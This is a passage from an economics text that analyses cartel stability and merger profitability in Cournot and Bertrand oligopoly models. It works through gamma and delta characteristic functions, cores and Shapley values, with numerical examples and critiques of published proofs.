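If a merger reduced costs, the outsiders might lose. But in the market with equal costs, a cartel of two would have to cut its unit cost by more than 30 to push the price below its original level of 40. This is impossible because the unit cost is only 10.

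The outsider often gains more than the firms that merge. The next table compares their gains when two of three separate firms merge.

| Merger | Gain to the pair | Gain to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, any two firms | −200.00 | 700.00 |
| Unequal costs, firms 1 and 2 | 15.28 | 404.86 |
| Unequal costs, firms 1 and 3 | 165.28 | 354.86 |
| Unequal costs, firms 2 and 3 | 48.61 | 471.53 |

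A firm may therefore want its rivals to form a cartel but refuse to join one itself. Chan expects collusion to be hard to maintain for this reason.

### Mergers that lose money

In the first row of the table, two firms with equal costs earn 900 each, or 1,800 in total, when all three firms are separate. If they merge, they earn 1,600. The merger leaves them 200 worse off even though they keep the same production methods and no longer compete with each other.

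The loss comes from the third firm's reaction. When the two firms act separately, each ignores the harm that its extra units do to the other. Once they merge, they account for that harm and cut their joint output from 60 units to 40. This leaves more room in the market, so the third firm expands from 30 units to 40. The price rises from 40 to 50, but not enough to make up for the pair selling a third less.

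Many cartels exist even though two firms in the standard model have no reason to form one. Abe calls this the merger paradox, following a discussion that goes back to Salant, Switzer and Reynolds in 1983. Abe explains it by differences in firms' costs, since a merger can save money by moving production to the firm with lower costs.

The price rule shows how large the difference must be. If a merger closes a group with margin M_k, the surviving partner's margin rises from M_i to M_i + M_k/m. The two partners gain if the square of this new margin exceeds the sum of the squares of the old ones, which simplifies to

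M_i / M_k > (m² − 1) / (2m).

With three groups, the right side is 4/3. In the market with unequal costs, the separate firms' margins are 37.50, 27.50 and 17.50. The ratio exceeds 4/3 for every pair, though only barely for firms 1 and 2, so every merger in that market is profitable. When costs are equal, the ratio is 1, and two groups gain by merging only if they are the last two and create a monopoly. Cartels that absorb more firms at once can also be profitable.

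Abe's introduction states that when one of three firms has a cost advantage, it and one of the others gain by merging if the advantage is more than 1/16 of the gap between a and the ordinary unit cost. The fraction should be 1/13, which follows from Abe's general formula and agrees with the ratio of 4/3. With costs of 12, 20 and 20, the advantage is 8/110 of the gap, which lies between 1/16 and 1/13, and the merger reduces the two firms' joint profit from 1,772.50 to 1,764. If the low cost is 10, the merger raises their joint profit from 1,850 to 1,877.78.

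The paradox does not depend on constant unit costs either. Currarini and Marini consider firms whose total cost is half the square of their output, so a cartel saves money by spreading production across its members. This saving reduces the loss from merging but does not eliminate it. With the demand of the example market, three such firms earn 1,014 each when separate. If two of them merge, they earn 2,000 together, 28 less than before.

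### The flaw in Chan's argument for superadditivity

The game with equal costs is not superadditive, because two firms can lose by merging. Chan nevertheless writes that, for games derived from play between groups, "weak superadditivity is a minimal property to expect from worth functions". The argument is that merged groups can always keep doing what they did before, so they are sure of at least their previous total as long as the other firms' grouping does not change.

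Chan's model requires every firm to have a different cost, but the claim still fails under that condition. With costs of 10, 11 and 12, the second and third firms earn a total of 1,711.63 if they act separately and 1,547.11 if they form a cartel.

The table shows where the argument fails. It gives the joint profit of two firms with a cost of 10 at several levels of their own output and the third firm's.

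| Output of the pair | Third firm sells 30 | Third firm sells 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 45 | 2,025 | 1,575 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Before the merger, the pair sells 60 units and earns 1,800, while the third firm sells 30 units. The merged pair can still sell 60 units, but if the third firm kept selling 30, the pair would earn more by selling 45, so 60 and 30 is no longer an equilibrium. Because the pair wants to cut back, the third firm has no reason to stay at 30. In the new equilibrium the third firm sells 40, and if the pair then went back to selling 60, it would earn only 1,200.

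Chan thus holds the outsiders' grouping fixed and treats their output as fixed too. The third firm remains a group of one after the merger, but its output rises by a third. The pair could avoid the loss only by committing to 60 units before the third firm chose its output, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium with simultaneous choices.

The same argument is sound for maximin worths, which hold whatever the outsiders do. It is also sound for Nash worths if the outsiders have a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, because a merger then gives them no reason to change it. Quantity competition does not meet this condition, because a group's best output always depends on how much its rivals sell.

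The mistake also affects another proof in Chan's preprint. Chan argues that the core is never empty under the gamma assumption because the game is convex. But every convex game is superadditive, and the example with costs of 10, 11 and 12 is not, so the game need not be convex. The conclusion may still be true, and Currarini and Marini prove it for equal costs by a different method.

### Which games can come from Nash play

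Chan's main results run in the opposite direction. They start from a table of worths and ask whether there is some game among the players whose equilibria produce it. Chan proves four theorems:

- Any partition function in which merging groups always gain can arise from Nash equilibrium.
- Any characteristic function in which merging groups never lose can arise from Nash equilibrium.
- The first result also holds under rationalizability, a weaker requirement that rules out only the strategies no player could sensibly choose given what the others might sensibly do.
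- Any partition function in which merging groups never lose can arise from trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium that survives small mistakes by the players.

The proofs build the game directly from the table. Each player names a group to which it belongs, and the payoffs make it best for every group to have all its members name that group. Suppose two players are worth nothing apart and 10 together. One version of Chan's construction gives them these payoffs, with player 1's first:

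| | Player 2 names itself | Player 2 names the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names itself | 0, 0 | 6, −10 |
| Player 1 names the pair | −10, 6 | 5, 5 |

When the players act separately, each does better by naming itself, whatever the other does, so both earn 0. If they act as one, they choose the outcome with the highest total, where both name the pair and earn 10 between them. These equilibrium payoffs match the worths. Chan shows that suitable payoffs exist for any number of players.

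These theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions. The table for costs of 10, 20 and 30 meets the first theorem's condition, since every merger is profitable. The table for equal costs fails that condition, even though it was constructed from Nash play. The theorems are also of little use for studying a particular market, because a table of worths can be consistent with Nash equilibrium in an invented game of naming groups and still be wrong for the industry it is supposed to describe.

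Chan published the theorems in the journal *Games* as *Non-Cooperative Representations of Cooperative Games* (2025). This version leaves out the formula for quantity competition and its derivation, but repeats the argument for superadditivity almost word for word. The proofs use games in which every coalition has a dominant strategy, and Chan acknowledges that such games are rare in economic situations.

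The journal also released the referees' reports on Chan (2025). None of the three referees questioned the argument for superadditivity. One called the reliance on dominant strategies "extremely restrictive" and noted that the main theorems had been public for more than a year. Chan replied that the article refined the presentation and contained no new theorems. The same referee suspected that the second theorem would fail if mergers helped outsiders. Chan answered, correctly, that the theorem concerns characteristic functions, which exclude such effects by definition. Another referee thought the first draft read like an incomplete study and that the revision had not fundamentally raised its scientific significance. This referee was still willing to accept it with a clearer statement of its limits.

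Chan is less convincing on the cost of agreements. A referee objected to the assumption that players can make binding agreements for free, and Chan replied that any cost can simply be subtracted from the coalition's worth without affecting the proofs. But the subtraction can remove the property the proofs rely on. If two firms are worth 100 each apart and 210 together, they gain by merging. If organising the cartel costs them 20, they are worth only 190 together, and none of the four theorems applies.

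## Choosing what the other firms do after a breakaway

A Nash equilibrium determines how much each group of firms produces once we know what the groups are. The economist must separately assume which groups will exist after a firm leaves the cartel and whether some of them commit to an output before the others. In the example market, whether a full cartel is stable depends on these two assumptions.

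As early as 1986, *A Game Theoretic-Mathematical Programming Analysis of Cooperative Phenomena in Oligopolistic Markets* defined three characteristic functions for a single oligopoly, each based on a different assumption about how firms behave, and examined whether the firms would form a grand coalition under each one.

### Grouping and timing

In the market with equal costs, under gamma, where the remaining firms separate, a firm that leaves alone earns 900 and a pair that leaves together earns 1,600. The core is therefore every division of the 3,600 that gives each firm at least 900, because any two firms then receive at least 1,800, which is more than they could earn by leaving as a pair.

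Under delta, where the other two firms stay together, a firm that leaves alone earns 1,600. The cartel would have to pay out 4,800 to keep all three firms, but it has only 3,600, so the core is empty.

Both calculations assume that all firms choose output at the same time. Currarini and Marini also consider a leaver that commits to its output first, after which the remaining firms respond separately. If the leaver sells q units, each of the other two sells (120 − q)/3, and the margin on every unit is also (120 − q)/3. The leaver's profit is q × (120 − q)/3, which reaches its maximum of 1,200 at 60 units. This is exactly a third of the cartel's profit, so the equal division is the only one in the core.

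The table shows what a lone leaver earns under each combination of grouping and timing.

| | Leaver commits first | All choose at once | Remaining firms commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining firms separate | 1,200 | 900 | 400 |
| Remaining firms together | 1,800 | 1,600 | 900 |

In the last column, the leaver responds to outputs the others have already fixed. If the others act separately, they sell 40 units each, and the leaver sells 20 at a margin of 20. If they act together, they sell 60 in total, and the leaver sells 30 at a margin of 30. Whenever the leaver's profit exceeds 1,200, no division of the cartel's profit is stable. When it is 400, a firm might stay in the cartel for a ninth of the profit.

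Currarini and Marini extend the three main results to any number of firms with equal, constant unit costs. The gamma core always contains the equal division and many other divisions. With ten firms, for example, an equal share is 360 and a lone leaver earns 119. The delta core is empty whenever there are at least three firms. A group that leaves under delta earns 1,600 whatever its size, so any group with fewer than four ninths of the firms earns more by leaving than it would from equal shares. If the leaver commits first, the core contains only the equal division. With n firms, the leaver sells 60 units and each of the others sells 60/n. The margin is also 60/n, so the leaver earns 3,600/n, the same as an equal share.

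They also report that this last core can be empty when a firm's total cost is half the square of its output, because a lone leader would then earn more than an equal share. That is a mistake. With the demand of the example market, a full cartel of three such firms earns 3,621, or 1,207 each. A lone leader sells 32.5 units, its rivals respond with about 24.4 each, and it earns 1,056. A pair that leads earns 1,024 per member. In general, each member of a leading group of s firms out of n earns

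2 × 130² / ((n − s + 2) × (n + 3s + 2)),

and this is largest when s equals n. The equal division is therefore always in the core.

### Unequal costs

Differences in cost can make the delta core non-empty, but only if they are large. With costs of 10, 20 and 30, the three firms could earn 1,877.78, 1,111.11 and 711.11 by leaving the cartel individually. These profits add up to 3,700, which is 100 more than the cartel earns, so the core is still empty.

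With costs of 10, 25 and 40, the claims are 2,025, 900 and 400, or 3,325 in total. The two less efficient firms now have much less to gain by competing, while the monopoly profit is still 3,600. The cartel can therefore meet all three claims and has 275 left to divide as it likes.

Chan proves that, with more than two firms, the delta core is empty if costs are close enough together or demand is high enough. Higher demand has this effect because the same gaps in cost matter less in a bigger market. For example, if the price at which demand falls to zero rises from 130 to 200 and the costs stay at 10, 25 and 40, the firms' total claims rise to 9,392 but the monopoly profit rises to only 9,025, so the core is empty again.

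Under gamma, the core with costs of 10, 20 and 30 is not empty, and it reflects the firms' efficiency.

| Firm | Lowest share in the core | Highest share in the core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10 | 1,406 | 2,489 | 1,797 |
| Cost of 20 | 756 | 1,722 | 1,089 |
| Cost of 30 | 306 | 1,422 | 714 |

Maximin with unlimited capacity gave each of these firms a Shapley value of 1,200 and allowed any division. Under gamma, an equal division is unstable because the most efficient firm would leave to earn 1,406.

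### Outsiders who do not react

Some authors also use the name "delta" for a characteristic function that Leon Petrosyan and Georges Zaccour proposed, in which the outsiders keep the outputs they had when all firms were separate. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Models of the Cournot Oligopoly* applies both this function and von Neumann and Morgenstern's to quantity competition.

In the market with equal costs, the outsider keeps selling 30 units after the other two firms merge. The pair starts from a margin of 90, sells 45 units and earns 2,025, compared with 1,600 under Hart and Kurz's delta assumption. A lone firm earns 900 when the others sell 60 units. Each firm's share in the core therefore lies between 900 and 1,575. Maximin gave the same figures for firms with a capacity of 30.

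The outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the pair sells 45 units, the outsider would earn more by selling 37.5 than 30. But the function is convenient, because a single equilibrium gives the outsiders' outputs needed to calculate every coalition's worth. The function also helps settle whether the gamma core can ever be empty.

### Chan's proof for the gamma core

Chan's proof that the gamma core is never empty relies on the game being convex, which it need not be, as the market with costs of 10, 11 and 12 has already shown. The proof sets out to establish that, for any two cartels S and T,

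v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S and T combined) + v(the members they share).

The proof compares margins instead of profits, starting with the weight on a, the price at which demand falls to zero, in each margin. With three firms, this weight is 1/4 for a lone firm and 1/3 for a pair, so two lone firms have a combined weight of 1/2. Chan compares this with 8/15, the sum of 1/3 for the pair and 1/5 for the members that the two firms share. But two different lone firms share no members, so the 1/5 should be zero, which leaves 1/3, less than 1/2.

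The proof also has a wrong sign in its last case, which affects cartels that do share a member. With costs of 10, 25 and 40, the pair of firms 1 and 3 has a margin of 45 and the pair of firms 2 and 3 has a margin of 30, which add up to 75. The full cartel's margin of 60 and firm 3's margin of 11.25 add up to only 71.25, so Chan's inequality for margins fails. The inequality for profits still holds, since the two pairs' profits add up to 2,925 and those of the full cartel and firm 3 add up to 3,727.

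Chan's conclusion is nevertheless true, and the Petrosyan and Zaccour function gives a short proof. Suppose a group forms in the example market, with any unit costs, and the outsiders keep their old outputs. The group's starting margin, M, is the sum of its members' old outputs plus the largest of those outputs. In the equal-cost market, for instance, a pair has M = 30 + 30 + 30 = 90. The group sells M/2 units and earns M²/4.

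Suppose the firms join the cartel in order of cost, lowest first, and each receives the profit it adds. After the first firm, each newcomer raises M by its own old output. Because profit depends on the square of M, the same increase in M adds more profit when M is larger. A firm therefore adds at least as much by joining all the firms with lower costs as by joining only some of them. It also adds more than it could earn alone, because a firm with an old output of q earns q² by itself and adds at least 5q²/4 when it joins a more efficient firm. Every group thus receives at least M²/4 in total.

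Under gamma, no group can earn more than this, because the outsiders respond to a merger by producing more. The full cartel's profit is the same in both games, so the division is in the gamma core too. When the firms' costs are 10, 11 and 12, it pays them 946, 1,136 and 1,518 respectively. One stable division is enough to show that the core is not empty, although a cartel is unlikely to choose one that pays its least efficient firm the most. Equal shares of 1,200 are also stable here.

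Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, argues that the gamma core is non-empty for a wider class of demand and cost functions. The argument requires each firm's revenue to be a concave function of all the firms' outputs. A falling, concave price schedule doesn't guarantee this, although Chander states that it does. The example market's straight-line price schedule is falling and concave, but a firm's revenue there fails the condition, just as its profit failed Zhao's. The assumption therefore excludes the textbook market, which the proof above already covers.

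### What suits the firms left behind

Gamma and delta are guesses about what the remaining firms will do, so we can ask which would earn those firms more. The table shows their total profit under each after one firm leaves a cartel of equal firms.

| Firms before the breakaway | Equal share in the full cartel | Remaining firms together | Remaining firms all separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
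| 4 | 900 | 1,600 | 1,728 |
| 5 | 720 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 600 | 1,600 | 1,469 |
| 10 | 360 | 1,600 | 1,071 |

With three or four firms in the market, the firms left behind earn more by acting separately, which supports the gamma assumption. With five, they earn the same either way. With six or more, they earn more by staying together than if they all act separately, because that many separate firms would compete away most of the profit.

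They also have options between these extremes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2012), in *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms*, give a formula for the outsiders' joint profit when they form j groups. In the example market it is

14,400 × j / (j + 2)².

The remaining firms' combined profit is highest, at 1,800, when they split into two rival groups. With four or more firms in the industry, neither gamma nor delta allows this split. The leaver would then earn 900, regardless of the number of firms. That equals its share of a four-firm cartel's profit and exceeds its share of any larger cartel's, so a full cartel of five or more firms would be unstable.

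But the remaining firms also have separate interests, so joint profit alone doesn't determine what they will do. Suppose five remaining firms split into a pair and a group of three. Each group earns 900, so each member of the larger group gets 300 if they share equally. A member that left to produce alone would earn 576.

In *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, Kóczy deals with this problem by treating the remaining firms as players in a smaller game of the same kind. An economist using this method first finds which arrangements are stable among those firms, then calculates from this what the leaver can expect. With three equal firms, the two left behind earn more apart than together, so they separate. The leaver then earns 900, and the full cartel has a stable division.

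With costs of 10, 20 and 30, the same reasoning gives the opposite prediction. Whichever firm leaves, the other two stay together because they earn more that way. The leavers' claims then total the 3,700 calculated earlier, and the core is empty. Cost differences make mergers more profitable, but in this case they also make the full cartel harder to hold together, because a firm that leaves can count on its former partners to keep colluding.

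### The arguments for gamma and delta

Hart and Kurz's original definitions suggest that the gamma assumption fits an agreement that lapses when any member withdraws, while the delta assumption fits one that continues to bind the remaining members. In their models, each firm announces a list of the partners it wants. Under the gamma rule, a cartel forms only if every firm on the list announces the same list. If one of three firms withdraws, the other two have still listed all three, so no cartel forms. Under the delta rule, all firms that announce the same list form a cartel, even if others on the list do not join them, so the remaining two stay together.

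Chander argues that the firms left behind would choose to separate. The argument uses a game with repeated rounds, in each of which every firm announces whether it will cooperate. Those that agree form a cartel, then decide together whether to put it into effect or dissolve it. If all firms end up separate, another round follows, and waiting does not reduce the firms' payoffs.

Suppose one of three equal firms refuses to cooperate. The other two can form a cartel and earn 800 each. If they dissolve it instead and the third firm joins in the next round, they earn 1,200 each, which makes dissolving more profitable. The third firm foresees that it will never collect the 1,600 that an outsider earns when the other two form a cartel, so it joins at once. Chander concludes that the full cartel is the only equilibrium outcome whenever the gamma core is non-empty and the firms share the profit according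 to a division in it.

Chander's reasoning is circular, since it shows that the third firm will join if partial cartels always dissolve, and that partial cartels will dissolve if the third firm is about to join. This makes the full cartel a possible equilibrium, but there can be others. For example, in the market with costs of 10, 20 and 30, suppose that the full cartel would pay each firm its Shapley value, but firm 1 refuses to join in every round, and firms 2 and 3 form a cartel whenever it refuses. Firm 1 earns 1,878, more than the 1,797 it would get in the full cartel. Firms 2 and 3 would lose by dissolving their cartel while firm 1 keeps refusing, since they earn 1,111 together and 1,063 apart. No firm has a reason to change its plan, so this is also an equilibrium.

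For more than three firms, Chander's argument requires that in every partial arrangement at least one group of two or more firms earns less than it would in the full cartel. Chander first derives this condition from superadditivity, which the equal-cost market lacks, but suggests that the condition alone is enough. Equal firms do meet it. If they form k groups, each group earns 14,400/(k + 1)². The largest group contains at least 1/k of the firms, so its share of the full cartel's profit would be at least 3,600/k. With two or more groups, this is always more than it earns now. The largest group therefore has a reason to restore the full cartel, but whether it can depends on the other firms' willingness to return.

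Eric Maskin, whose work Chander discusses, assumed that a refusal is final. In Maskin's example, any two of three players can produce a public good, and the third benefits without contributing. All three together are worth 24, the three possible pairs are worth 12, 13 and 14, and a player left outside a pair gets 9. A player who moves early can refuse to join, leave the other two to form a pair, and collect 9. To form the coalition of all three, this player would have to pay the others 10 and 9 and keep only 5. The dispute between Chander and Maskin is about commitment. The other firms may prefer to wait if a firm that leaves can easily return, but if it can make its departure irreversible, for example by signing long-term contracts with customers, they have to do as well as they can without it.

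In *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, Bloch and van den Nouweland propose axioms that a leaver's expectations should satisfy and work out which rules satisfy them. One axiom, subset consistency, roughly requires a group and a part of that group to have compatible expectations about the same outsiders. Another requires these expectations to respond to how the outsiders were grouped before. Only the projection rule, under which the outsiders stay grouped as they were, satisfies both. After a breakaway from the full cartel, the projection rule is the same as the delta assumption.

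The same article supports a pessimistic rule, under which a leaver expects the other firms to form whichever grouping is worst for it. In quantity competition this is complete separation, so the pessimistic rule leads to gamma. Bloch and van den Nouweland consider the cores under both rules natural candidates for studying stability. They show that only the pessimistic rule generates superadditive games, but the example market with equal costs is not superadditive even under this rule, because two firms lose by merging.

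The axioms make delta a coherent expectation, but they don't depend on the remaining firms' profits. With three equal firms, a firm that leaves expects the other two to stay together even though they would give up 200 in profit by doing so. With costs of 10, 20 and 30, staying together is in the remaining firms' interests. An economist therefore needs to know the firms' costs to judge how strong the case for delta is in a particular market.

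### Leavers who are unsure

A firm may not know how its former partners will regroup. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Cooperative oligopoly games*, assume that the firm treats every possible grouping as equally likely. They argue that the number of groupings grows so fast with the number of firms that a firm cannot work out which one will occur. Ten firms can group themselves in 115,975 ways.

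With three firms, the two that remain can either stay together or separate, and the leaver gives each possibility a probability of one half. The leaver must choose its output without knowing which has happened, while the others know how they are grouped. Its best choice is 35.3 units. Its margin is then 42.4 if the others stay together and 28.2 if they separate, so its expected profit is 1,246. This is slightly more than the equal share of 1,200, so the core is empty.

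The result depends on the exact probability. If p is the probability that the other two firms stay together, the leaver expects to earn

14,400 × ((2 + p) / (8 + p))².

This equals 900 when p is 0, 1,600 when p is 1, and 1,200 when p is about 43.5 per cent. A full cartel of three equal firms is stable only if a firm considering leaving thinks the chance that the others will stay together is below about 43.5 per cent.

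If all groupings of the outsiders are equally likely, the core is empty for three to ten firms and non-empty for eleven or more. This seems odd because economists usually expect large cartels to be harder to sustain. However, when there are many outsiders, most groupings split them into several groups, and only one grouping puts them all in a single cartel. A leaver therefore expects more competition as the number of firms grows, and its expected profit falls faster than its share of the cartel's profit.

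Their 2012 article replaces equal probabilities with probabilities that favour groupings in which the outsiders earn more. Each grouping is weighted by e raised to the power of the outsiders' joint profit. With these weights, the core is empty for three to eleven firms and non-empty for twelve or more. The threshold also depends on the shape of demand. If the quantity sold is 1 − p², where p is now the price, the core is non-empty only with at least 205 firms.

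These thresholds depend on the unit in which the economist measures profit. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use a market where the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, so the outsiders' joint profit never exceeds 0.125. The weights are then almost equal, which explains why the threshold moves only from eleven to twelve. In the example market, the outsiders earn 1,800 in two groups and 1,728 in three. The weight on a grouping with two groups is therefore e⁷² times the weight on one with three, and the leaver is practically certain that the others will form two groups. The leaver expects to earn 900, so the core is empty whether there are five firms or fifty. Because a change of currency should not decide whether a cartel is stable, the model needs an extra parameter for how strongly probabilities respond to profit, and an economist would have to estimate it from data.

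A more robust result in the same article is that, when the price schedule is linear or concave, the core under a more pessimistic belief is at least as large. A belief is more pessimistic if it puts more probability on groupings with many groups. Gamma is the extreme case, since it puts all the probability on complete separation. Kóczy (2019), in *A bizonytalan kifizetésű kooperatív játékok kockázati magja*, finds a similar pattern for games with uncertain payoffs, where the core grows as players become more cautious about the risk of leaving. Part of the stability that gamma predicts therefore comes from assuming that a firm that leaves expects the worst grouping.

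### When the remaining firms commit first

The August 2026 preprint *A Failed Cartel* combines the delta grouping with a different order of moves. After one firm leaves, the others remain a cartel and choose their output first, knowing how the leaver will respond. The main example has three firms with linear demand and costs that rise with the square of output. The table gives each firm's profit in millions.

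| | Each remaining firm | Leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Full cartel | 1,372.5 | 1,372.5 |
| One firm leaves, the others stay together | 1,164.5 | 1,296.9 |
| All separate | 1,152.9 | 1,152.9 |

By the preprint's figures, a firm that leaves the full cartel does better than the firms it leaves behind, but earns 5.5 per cent less than it did in the cartel. This contradicts the preprint's description of the market as one with a strong incentive for a single firm to deviate. The remaining firms earn slightly more together than they would apart, so in this example the delta grouping suits them and still deters a lone leaver.

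The order of moves accounts for the result. If the leaver and the remaining pair chose their outputs at the same time, the leaver would earn almost 12 per cent more than its share of the full cartel's profit. Because the pair commits first, it can keep its output high and force the leaver to sell less. In the example market with constant costs, the leaver's profit likewise falls from 1,600 to 900 when the remaining pair moves first.

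The protection weakens as the number of firms grows. With four firms, the preprint's formulas give a lone leaver 8 per cent more than its share of the full cartel, because each member's share shrinks faster than the profit available outside. The protection also requires that the remaining firms be able to commit before the leaver does. That is plausible if they control most of the capacity and have already announced their production plans, but less so if the leaver has secretly built a new plant and signed up customers. Currarini and Marini's assumption that the leaver moves first would then fit better, and with constant costs the leaver would earn 1,800 if the others stayed together.

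## Working out the worth when firms choose prices

The choice between gamma and delta can change the prediction when firms choose quantities, but not when they set prices for an identical product. In that case, a cartel's profit depends on the lowest price at which any outsider is willing to sell, however the outsiders group themselves.

### Identical products with different costs

Suppose the three firms have unit costs of 10, 20 and 30 and no capacity limits. Under maximin, a cartel that charges more than its unit cost sells nothing if an outsider charges slightly less, and a cartel that charges its unit cost or less makes no profit. Any cartel that leaves out a firm can therefore guarantee itself a profit of only 0. Letting the outsiders commit first doesn't help the cartel, because it can't make a profit if any one of them charges 10.

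Chan notes that the worths are the same as in quantity competition, where outsiders flood the market instead of undercutting. The Shapley value is again 1,200 for each firm, and the core again contains every division that gives no firm a negative share. With identical products and unlimited capacity, maximin gives the same prediction for two kinds of competition that lead to very different prices.

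In a Nash equilibrium, the group with the lowest cost serves the whole market at the unit cost of the next cheapest group, which would undercut it if it charged more. If firm 1 acts alone, it charges 20 and sells 110 units, earning 10 on each for a profit of 1,100. If firms 1 and 2 form a cartel, the only outsider has a cost of 30, so they sell 100 units at 30 and earn 2,000. A cartel of firms 1 and 3 still faces firm 2, so it earns the same 1,100 as firm 1 alone. Firms 2 and 3 earn nothing, separately or together. A cartel of all three firms earns the monopoly profit of 3,600.

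The rule holds only if the next cheapest group's cost is below the monopoly price, which is 70 here. If the other two firms had costs of 80 and 90, firm 1 would charge 70 and earn 3,600 without a cartel. Chan's condition that every group produces in the quantity game also excludes this case.

As in the quantity game, high-cost firms cannot become a stronger competitor by colluding, so firm 1 earns 1,100 whether or not firms 2 and 3 collude. The worths form a characteristic function, as they do under maximin, but here the outsiders pursue their own profit.

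### Which equilibrium the figures assume

To obtain a single equilibrium, Chan assumes that a firm doesn't produce when the price equals its unit cost. Otherwise firms 1 and 2 might share the buyers at a price of 20. Firm 1 would then want to charge slightly less, but there is no highest price below 20 for it to choose.

The figures also require that no firm offers to sell below its cost. Suppose that firm 2 charges 15 and that buyers choose firm 1 when the two prices are equal. Firm 1's best reply is to charge 15 too, which earns it 575. Firm 2 sells nothing, so it loses no money and has no reason to change its price. This is also a Nash equilibrium, and the same argument works for any price from 10 to 20. Firm 1's equilibrium profit could therefore be anything from 0 to 1,100, and its maximin worth is 0. Nash equilibrium alone doesn't rule out the undercutting that maximin assumes, so the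 economist must also assume that firms don't make offers they would regret if buyers accepted them.

### The Shapley value and the core

The table shows what each firm adds to the cartel's worth in each of the six orders in which the firms could join.

| Order of joining | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1,100 | 900 | 1,600 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 0 |
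| 2, 1, 3 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2,083 | 983 | 533 |

A shorter calculation gives the same result. Firm 1 can earn the first 1,100 by itself. Raising the price from 20 to 30 brings in another 900 but requires firm 2's agreement, so firms 1 and 2 split that equally and get 450 each. Raising it from 30 to 70 brings in another 1,600 and requires all three firms, so each gets 533 of that. Firm 3 never produces and would earn nothing on its own, but the cartel pays it 533 for not holding the price down to 30.

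Price competition rewards low costs more than quantity competition does. Under gamma, the Shapley values in the quantity game were 1,797, 1,089 and 714.

The Shapley value is in the core. Firm 1 gets 2,083, more than the 1,100 it could earn alone. Firms 1 and 2 together get 3,067, more than the 2,000 they could earn without firm 3, and firms 1 and 3 together get 2,617, more than the 1,100 they could earn without firm 2. Firms 2 and 3 would earn nothing without firm 1, so they have no reason to leave either.

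Chan proves that both features hold for any number of firms with different costs. The Shapley value always gives more to a firm with a lower cost. If two firms could each join the same cartel, the one with the lower cost would make it worth at least as much as the other would, and in some cases more. The Shapley value is also always in the core, because the game is convex.

Chan's convexity proof for the price game is correct, unlike the one for the quantity game. Take two cartels that both include firm 1, and consider the members they share. These members face every outsider of either cartel, and the cheapest outsider sets their price, so their worth equals the smaller of the two cartels' worths. The combined cartel has fewer outsiders than either, so it is worth at least as much as the larger. Adding the two comparisons gives convexity. For example, firms 1 and 2 are worth 2,000 and firms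 1 and 3 are worth 1,100, for a total of 3,100. The full cartel's worth plus that of firm 1, the member the two cartels share, is 4,700. If one of the cartels doesn't include firm 1, it is worth nothing and the inequality still holds.

The core is still wide. Firm 1's share can be anywhere from 1,100 to 3,600, firm 2's from 0 to 2,500 and firm 3's from 0 to 1,600. Firm 1 can receive everything but, unlike in the maximin core, it cannot be left with nothing. Equal shares of 1,200 are also in the core, but they give firm 1 only 100 more than its minimum. If firm 2's cost were 22 instead of 20, firm 1 could earn 1,296 alone and would reject an equal division.

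The full cartel is also stable under gamma and delta. In the quantity game with the same costs, the delta core was empty because the three firms' claims totaled 3,700. Here the three single firms' claims total only 1,100.

### Identical products with equal costs

If all three firms have a unit cost of 10, single firms and pairs are worth 0 in a Nash equilibrium. At any price above 10, a rival could take the whole market by charging slightly less, so competition drives the price to 10 and leaves no profit. The full cartel has no rivals and is worth 3,600.

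These are the maximin worths, so the two methods give the same unrestricted core and the same Shapley value of 1,200 each. Lardon (2019), in *Convexity of Bertrand oligopoly TU-games with differentiated products*, observes that outsiders who charge their unit cost fit all four assumptions (alpha, beta, gamma and delta). Here, an outsider that seeks its own profit does as much damage as a hostile one. Ordinary competition can therefore produce an uninformative core, so such a core doesn't prove that an economist has assumed implausible threats.

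The core can be this wide even when costs differ slightly. With costs of 10, 11 and 12, firm 1 is worth 119 alone and 236 with firm 2, so the core excludes very little. The Shapley values of 1,299, 1,180 and 1,121 are close to equal shares. In this market, the Nash method is informative only to the extent that costs differ.

The result also depends on when firms produce. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, study firms that choose their output first and set prices after everyone has seen the output levels. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is that of quantity competition. Profits fall to zero only if firms can set their prices first and then produce as much as buyers order. For cement firms that must build kilns years in advance, the worths from the quantity game may be a better guide, even though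 these firms quote prices.

Buyers are passive in all these calculations. Lardon cites a 1978 model of price competition by Mamoru Kaneko in which groups of firms and consumers can agree to trade among themselves. The core of that game is empty when there are more than two firms.

### Products that differ

Most firms that set prices don't lose every customer when a rival is slightly cheaper, because their products differ in some way. Economists who study cartels of such firms often use a demand system from Martin Shubik. Each firm's sales depend on

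V − pᵢ − r × (pᵢ − average price),

where pᵢ is the firm's own price, V is the price at which sales would stop if all firms charged the same, and r measures how readily buyers switch. When r is zero the products are unrelated, and as r grows they become perfect substitutes.

To match the example market, let V be 130 and r be 3, divide the expression by three, and give every firm a unit cost of 10. If a firm's margin is its price minus 10, it sells

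40 − its own margin + (the other two firms' margins)/3.

A firm that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales. Each of its two rivals gains a third of that unit, and nobody buys the remaining third. If all firms charge the same price, total sales are 130 minus that price, as before, so the full cartel still charges 70 and earns 3,600.

Three separate firms each choose a margin of 30, sell 30 units and earn 900. These happen to be the same figures as in quantity competition with identical products, which makes it easy to compare the effect of a merger in the two cases.

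Suppose two of the firms form a cartel. Each used to ignore the sales its partner gained when it raised its price, but the cartel counts those sales as its own. If the third firm kept its margin at 30, the two would raise theirs to 37.5, and their joint profit would rise from 1,800 to 1,875.

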